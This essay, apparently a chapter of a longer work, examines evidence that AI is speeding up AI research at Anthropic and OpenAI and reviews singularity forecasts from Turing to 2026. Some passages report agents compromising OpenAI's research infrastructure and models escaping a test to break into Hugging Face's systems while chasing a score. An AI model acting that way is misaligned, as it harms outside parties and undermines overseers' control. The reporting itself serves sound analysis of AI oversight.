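Anthropic has reported that each contributor merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The result depends heavily on how well extra code can substitute for a researcher's other work. Suppose that coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output and the amount of other work stays the same. If the two substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), eight times as much code doubles the output. If the elasticity is 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the same increase in code raises output by only about 14 per cent.

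### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with more access than any outside group had previously been given. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied headcount, training records, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

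METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

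The confidence interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. When METR varied its methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

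The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest so far. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If scores always rise by 10 points a year and one large run adds another 5, progress that year will be one and a half times the usual rate, even though nothing has permanently sped up. Ord calculates that, after allowing for the jump, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

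The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark trend was the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it, and the published trend alone is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

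### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It is confident that Anthropic did not simply start increasing its training computation at a faster rate. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

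Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent is redacted, but some of the evidence is public. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic finds promising directions because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which ones work. By Anthropic's count, in early 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

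Timing is weak evidence of a cause, since progress can also speed up when people invent a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a finding by the economists Imas and Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding, which was about training computation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running agents.

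For now, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make on its own the most important contributions to training a model, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. METR is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

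METR also says its main estimate could be wrong in either direction. The doubling may overstate how much faster useful progress has become, because the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. It may also understate the change, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice.

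The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

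On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a document for investors, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the first judgement is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

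### Why a doubled rate can still level off

A doubled rate doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic has also been adding people and computing power.

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the rate of progress. Suppose growth in staff and computing power would by itself raise a model's score by 10 points a year, and each point gained lets AI help add another half a point. The first 10 points then lead to 5 more, those 5 lead to 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, but it stays at 20 points a year. If the company stopped adding staff and computing power, progress would slow.

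The same arithmetic gives the long-run effect of weaker and stronger loops, where a strength of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual rate of progress, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would therefore fit a loop with about a quarter to two-thirds of the strength it needs. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it supplies 0.72 of the 1.9. This implies a strength of 0.38, lower than the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' main figures.

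These calculations assume that the rate has already settled, and it may not have. A runaway feedback loop would also double the rate before raising it further, and one year of data can't distinguish the two cases. The clearest sign of a runaway would be the rate rising to three and then four times its old level while staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better models have supplied much more research labour than he expected. That labour has sped up research even though computing power is not growing any faster than before, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips cancels any gain from extra labour, though the shortage could still take effect later. Research effort has also produced slightly more progress than he expected. Davidson now expects AI to take over all AI research sooner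 than he did before, but thinks the evidence leaves open whether progress would then keep accelerating.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more of its internal data than Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic, it has measured how often coding agents complete the jobs its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

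The success rates vary widely with the type of work.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If half the agents' tasks were monitoring and half were the coding in the last row, the agents would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If researchers then gave them nine monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise to about 74 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work.

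Because these were real tasks, they are better evidence than a benchmark of what agents contribute to research, but they are harder to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier version of the study published in September, used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken, and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. It found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

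By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Its models' progress has sped up far less. On OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods, but it suggests that OpenAI's rate is only about 17 per cent higher. More activity doesn't bring a proportionate gain in results, as Naam had argued from the company's earlier figures.

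### The gap between benchmarks and research

Using OpenAI's November data and allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates that agents complete 80 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 16 minutes, close to his earlier figure of about 15. Similar data from Google gives about nine minutes. The usual conversion from benchmark scores predicts much longer tasks: roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

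These figures are compatible with a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because 80 per cent is a much stricter standard, especially when some requests are impossible or badly explained. If 15 per cent of the requests were like that, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam adjusted for this, but nobody knows exactly how many requests were at fault. Task lengths are also measured differently. METR times generally skilled programmers on its benchmark tasks, and a specialist at an AI company might finish the same work up to ten times faster. This explains some of the gap, but not a difference of 33 or 41 times.

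METR has tried to make its tests more like real research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI capabilities. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

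Original ideas still come mostly from people too. OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas for two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who ran the first stage of training credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later training and safety still credited every core idea to people. Researchers may give themselves too much credit, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged in conversation. But the change between the two models is in the direction of full automation, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

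### Looking for faster discoveries in public

Outsiders can't inspect most company data, so METR has also looked for public signs of acceleration. In another METR note, from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had raised the rate at which people announced discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Records of these announcements don't depend on which benchmarks a company chooses or what it agrees to publish.

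A count of discoveries can give the same weight to a minor improvement and a famous theorem, and it may miss the most valuable algorithms because companies keep them secret. A rise in the count would show that AI had become useful for research in those fields, but that could happen even if AI were improving at a constant rate. The series for algorithms comes closest to measuring the self-improvement loop, but only if the discoveries make AI cheaper to train or run. The study came out before the 3SUM result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it can't reflect the latest models.

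Benchmarks can also miss this kind of progress. METR observed that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not started rising much faster, even as AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### The companies' own cautions

The companies that are automating their AI research do not claim to know how to automate all of it safely. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system. The company wrote that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement by systems that share human aims. It added that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that safety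 research may not keep pace.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra again because the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85 per cent of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

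Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to slow the use of AI to develop better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls fully automated self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He thinks today's AI can't achieve it but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the state of the art in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends on a trustworthy regulator and would favour established companies that can afford the lawyers.

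If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, however quickly AI learned to design its successors. A 90-day wait would allow about four. Engineers could use that time to look for dangerous aims in each model, though nobody has shown that two or three months is long enough to find them.

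## The forecast of about fifty years

Amodei's proposal to slow automated AI research is based on the assumption that machines may soon be able to design their successors without people. Forecasters have given dates for events of this kind since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. The fifth premise of the singularity hypothesis is that the process will begin within decades.

### The predictions

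The phrase "about fifty years" comes from Alan Turing's forecast of something much narrower than a singularity. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with storage for a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also thought that machines might soon help write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure, but he gave no date for a machine that outdoes its designers.

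No program played this well by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy fooled a third of its 30 judges, which technically met the forecast but impressed few researchers. The convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing was right that a computer could do it, but his date was about 25 years too early, and the program needed far more storage than he expected.

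Later forecasters predicted more than machines that could converse well. The roboticist Hans Moravec made separate predictions of when computers would match the brain's processing power and when machines would match its intelligence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reviewed how his predicted dates had changed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
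| Turing, 1950 | A computer does well at the imitation game | About 2000 | Missed by about 25 years |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, followed by an intelligence explosion | Probably before 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1974 | Hardware as powerful as the brain, given an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 | Nobody made the effort |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met early, on his estimate of the brain |
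| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Of the forecasts in the table that include an explosion, only Good's has expired. He called his prediction "more probable than not", and predictions made at such odds should be wrong fairly often, so one miss is weak evidence against his argument.

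Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making the same sort of claim for thirty years. Vinge's range ends in 2030, so his forecast can be proved wrong.

Human-level AI could also arrive when forecast without an intelligence explosion following it. Kurzweil left sixteen years between the two events, whereas Vinge speculated about the world a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first superhuman mind. If machines match people in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the first date, but the second will still depend on whether improvements keep making further improvements easy to find.

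### Extrapolating computing power

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all relied on the falling cost of computing. Moravec set out the method most explicitly:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to do the work of a brain.
2. Plot the cost of computing power over several decades.
3. Extend the line until a machine of an affordable price reaches the estimate.

In the early 1970s, Moravec first estimated that a computer would need a trillion operations a second to match the human brain. By the mid-1980s he had made a more careful estimate by calculating that a computer would need a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

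His estimate therefore rose a hundredfold, but at one doubling every two years, a hundredfold increase takes only about 13 years. The main strength of the method is that even a large error about the brain moves the date only moderately. A very large error still matters, however. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which a minority thought the biggest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of doubling, closing the gap would take 20 years on the first estimate and 66 on the second.

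The hardware forecasts have held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10 trillion operations a second, sooner and for less money than Moravec had forecast in 1988. But nobody had the software to make that machine think like a person.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, replied in effect that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. The success of neural networks supports Moravec more than McCarthy, since the methods worked far better once researchers had enough computing power to train them. But even Moravec expected human-level intelligence to arrive later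 than the hardware. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil added a much longer trend. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each major event in biological and technological evolution happened against how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.

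For example, suppose the major events on such a line happened 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, each a tenth of the one before. If the pattern continues, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day.

Kelly objected to this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. The chart's horizontal axis counts years before the present, so a line of this kind can only converge on the present. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. The journalist Kevin Drum had already extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped some decades short of the present, and found that the singularity should be happening now.

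Kelly overstated the point when he said that any graph on these scales has this property. If major events had come exactly ten years apart, the line would be flat. The illusion appears only when people choose more closely spaced milestones toward their own time, which is easy to do because they know recent history in much greater detail. Franklin, for example, might have counted the lightning rod, but few people today would include it in a list that begins with the origin of life.

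Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that nobody should extend the line to the present and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said the chart showed only that change had sped up. To make a forecast, he would plot time on an ordinary scale and check that some technology could sustain the trend.

Kelly also pointed out that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so it seems to turn sharply upwards wherever the chart ends. Kurzweil accepted this too, but replied that equal percentage gains can have unequal effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists noticed. The growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed daily life.

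Kelly's criticism therefore rules out the milestone chart as a source of dates, but Kurzweil didn't use it for his. He estimated that simulating the brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, used the higher figure to be cautious, and extended the trend in computing prices. For the software, he expected scientists to work out the principles behind the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. That period ended in 2026 and they have not done so, although AI has advanced quickly by other means. Even if machines reach the human level in 2029, as he predicted, an important part of his reasoning will have been wrong.

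In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil kept both dates and said AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. His version of the test is harder than Turing's because the $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews instead of five-minute ones.

### S-curves mistaken for exponentials

The physicist Theodore Modis accepts that many things have grown exponentially but denies that they will continue to. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

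X(t) = M / (1 + e<sup>−a(t − t₀)</sup>),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly an exponential. By the time the curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent higher, and Modis thinks most people would then see the difference. A trend that still looks exponential could therefore have only about a sevenfold increase left.

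Computing could also have a millionfold increase left, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Modis rules this out by assuming that nothing seriously affects society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size. He supports the assumption with three cases, including American oil production, which looked exponential until about 1951. But applying it to computing is circular, because the dispute is about whether computing is near its ceiling.

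Modis made forecasts definite enough to check:

- **Transistors.** He expected less than an eightfold increase over the chips of the time. Intel's largest forthcoming processor had about 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. The best chips of 2022 had 114 billion.
- **Internet users.** He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, and to rise again only after poorer countries had built the infrastructure. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online.
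- **The American economy.** He expected growth to slow progressively from 2013. Output grew faster in the next ten years than in the previous ten, though the earlier decade included the financial crisis.

There may still be a ceiling, but these misses show how hard it is to locate from the early part of a curve. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off, as transistors did from electromechanical relays. Modis answers that these small S-curves lie within a large one, which levels off too. Growth must level off eventually, as he says, but his argument can't be used to predict when.

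In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis also reports that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he thinks none of them occurred. An S-curve puts the next milestone in about 2033. An advocate could reply that the 2017 invention of the kind of neural network behind today's language models was a milestone. Modis's test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, because its result depends on which events the person counting considers important.

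### Pinker, Gordon and Hofstadter

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in a 2008 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future isn't evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples were domed cities, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars, which futurists had promised in his childhood but which never arrived. He added that processing power doesn't solve problems by magic.

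The strongest version of this argument is about the burden of proof. Most radical forecasts fail, so anyone making a new one needs evidence of a mechanism. In 2008, advocates had long-run charts of computing prices but no machine that could do useful AI research. Pinker was also right that Virginia Tech's supercomputer would not become intelligent by itself. Since then, developers have found methods that turn more computing power into more capable AI, and outside researchers have measured faster progress at a company that uses AI to build AI. The burden of proof is still on the advocates, but they now have some evidence.

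The economist Robert Gordon looked for the singularity in growth statistics. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that output per hour of work in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the earlier rate and in 43 years at the later one. Computers became much faster and cheaper during the period when growth slowed. Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing changed nearly every part of life, and that a country can make each of those changes only once.

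Gordon's data are strong evidence against the belief that exponential progress in computing automatically speeds up everything else. They are weaker evidence against Good's hypothesis, which predicts rapid growth only after machines can improve their own designs, something they couldn't do in 2014. A self-improvement loop might also run for some time inside AI companies before it showed up in national statistics. The evidence against Good's hypothesis would be much stronger if productivity still grew at the old rate many years after AI systems took over AI research.

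The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was sceptical at first. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence and might not always want to play. In the same 2008 issue as Pinker, he accepted that a singularity might happen one day but doubted it would come within the next couple of centuries.

By 2023 language models had changed his mind. He told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse human beings, a prospect he found terrifying. His reversal is notable because he had spent decades thinking about how minds work and had no product to sell. But he was reacting to how capable the models were and offered no new argument that they would improve themselves at an accelerating rate, so his change of mind bears mainly on when human-level AI might arrive.

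### Surveys of experts

Asking many experts avoids relying on one person's charts, but the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is asked. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, two of which were people who had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. The median answers for superintelligence were a 10 per cent chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty, so the typical respondent expected superintelligence but not a sudden intelligence explosion.

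Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely the explosion argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In the results, published in 2017, 29 per cent called it likely or quite likely, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 50 per cent called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

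The labels make the researchers sound more dismissive than they were. "Unlikely" meant a probability of 21 to 40 per cent, and only the 26 per cent who chose "quite unlikely" gave the argument a probability of 20 per cent or less. The average is about 43 per cent if each answer is counted as the middle of its range. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, a majority gave the argument at least about an even chance. That survey came before nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research.

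In the same 2023 survey, the forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

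Expertise may not help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions for a 2012 study and found that over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

### Claims that it has already happened

In 2026 several heads of AI companies stopped giving dates and said that the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said so on 22 July, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. Sam Altman's declaration came out on a podcast three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying he had been waiting for it his whole life. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity".

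The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of them had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he considered several possible definitions. He argued that people have not merged with machines, that the future is no harder to foresee than before, and that nobody has built a machine that far surpasses every human at everything, as Good's definition requires. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks he had chosen to test for general intelligence. He also said technology had not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off.

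His point about control is the most open to doubt. Days before Altman spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus answered that a person had started the test with the usual safeguards removed. But TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) notes that OpenAI identified its own agent only days after the intrusion. Being able to switch a system off is little help if people don't know what it is doing. The incident was a failure of control but not an intelligence explosion, because the agent was pursuing a score that people had set and didn't build a successor.

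Altman's statements are hard to reconcile with Good's meaning. In June 2025 he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI that updates its code entirely by itself. When asked whether he thought the singularity had arrived, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered, "No, and nor does Altman", since Altman expects AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the models don't keep learning from their work.

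Three months later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defined the singularity in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), a speech to economists and bankers. He described it as AI drastically speeding up scientific and technical progress until people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems and an almost tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. Clark thus answered Marcus's complaint about the missing definition, but his claim, like Altman's, is about accelerating change rather than Good's loop. He quoted Vinge in support, though Vinge was describing what would happen once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress.

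### Current forecasts

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He is broadly sceptical that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within years, partly because extraordinary changes are rare. But he argues that the best objections to this view show at most that each step will be slower or more uneven than enthusiasts expect, and that none is decisive. In his view, a responsible sceptic has to plan for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

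He adds that enthusiasts have often forecast AI's abilities better than their critics have. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years has also held up surprisingly well. These are selected cases, and both concern what AI can do, so they are better evidence about the arrival of human-level AI than about an intelligence explosion afterwards.

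METR published one of the more specific forecasts in February 2026. A simple eight-parameter model by its researcher Thomas Kwa predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. If that happened, the premise about timing would hold, but progress would not necessarily keep accelerating.

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel brought forward his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier that year he had thought it was at least most of a decade away. After AI's successes in mathematics, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

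The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, within a little over two years. His median date for full automation, when the economy would no longer need human labour, was 2040. Superhuman AI could arrive years earlier, because an AI system could learn to do some work well long before anyone had built enough machines to do it all.
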